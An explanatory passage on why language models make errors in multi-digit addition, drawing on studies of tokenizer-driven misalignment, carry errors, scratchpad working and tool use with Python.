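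In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to write just the answer. Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The three named models date from 2025, and companies have since released stronger ones, so these results don't describe current systems.

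Most of the errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment, the answer begins as if one number had shifted sideways by a few places. In a "close carry" error, the model carries from a column that totals 9, or fails to carry from one that totals 10, counting any incoming carry. Together they accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude mostly made carry errors, and the other two mostly misaligned the numbers.

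The misalignments reflect how each model's tokenizer groups digits. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini models most often shifted it by one. GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end.

The carry errors looked largely independent, like the steps in Dziri and colleagues' calculation. About one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. An error rate of 1% per close carry would leave 86% of such sums right. Bie and colleagues checked where the first carry error occurred in sums with exactly 15 close carries. The positions roughly matched what independent errors would produce, although several models made fewer errors at the last close carry.

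Counting these errors separately by the sum of the column's own digits could help decide between a one-column lookahead and a noisy threshold. In nearly half of all close carries, the digits sum to 8 and a carry brings the total to 9, or they sum to 10 and no carry arrives. The one-column rule predicts no mistakes in these columns, because a sum of 8 never produces a carry and a sum of 10 always does. The noisy threshold predicts many, because the potential is close to 1.

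### Writing the carries down

A model that writes out its working can add one column at a time, as people do on paper, instead of resolving a whole carry chain in one pass. For 555 + 448, it can write that 5 + 8 = 13, so the units digit is 3 and the carry is 1. The carry is now a token in the text. On its next passes, the model attends to that token and to the two digits in the tens column, and writes that 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. The hundreds work in the same way. Each step uses two digits and one carry, however long the chain is, and the number of passes grows with the number of columns.

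Writing out the carries also stops small errors from building up. In one pass, the potentials for 555 + 448 and 555 + 444 differ by only 0.004. With written steps, the model only has to distinguish a column total of 9 from one of 10, then write the carry as exactly 0 or 1. This removes any imprecision in its internal activity that is too small to change the token, much as rounding removes small errors in Wei's multiplication network.

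Researchers initially trained models to write out the intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (2024) used a very detailed version. For 5 + 6, the scratchpad starts with the result and the carry set to 0. The digits 5 and 6 are copied out and removed from the two numbers. Next come their sum, 11, a result digit of 1 and a carry of 1, and then the final answer, 11. Because each step removes the digits it has used, the next digits to add are always in the same place in their numbers, which should also help the model line up digits correctly.

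A model that writes out its steps can still get the answer wrong, because small error rates add up over many steps. The written text also doesn't always determine the answer, since many of Qwen3-32B's correct sums followed wrong steps.

What a model writes before its answer also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, asking models to explain before answering left their accuracy about the same. Unlike a record of each carry, a general description of how to add gives the model nothing to look up later.

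The results in *AI-rithmetic* are harder to interpret because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason privately at length before they reply. Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer and didn't report how much reasoning came first, so it is unclear how much that reasoning helped. Their figures therefore measure neither one-pass ability alone nor what the models could do with careful written working.

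The effect of code is clearer, because the researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without it. With code, the model usually wrote a short Python program, and its accuracy did not fall as the numbers got longer, unlike that of the other models. Python adds whole numbers of any practical length exactly, so the model no longer has to line up columns or carry. The model still made occasional mistakes, because it either answered without running a program or miscopied the program's result.
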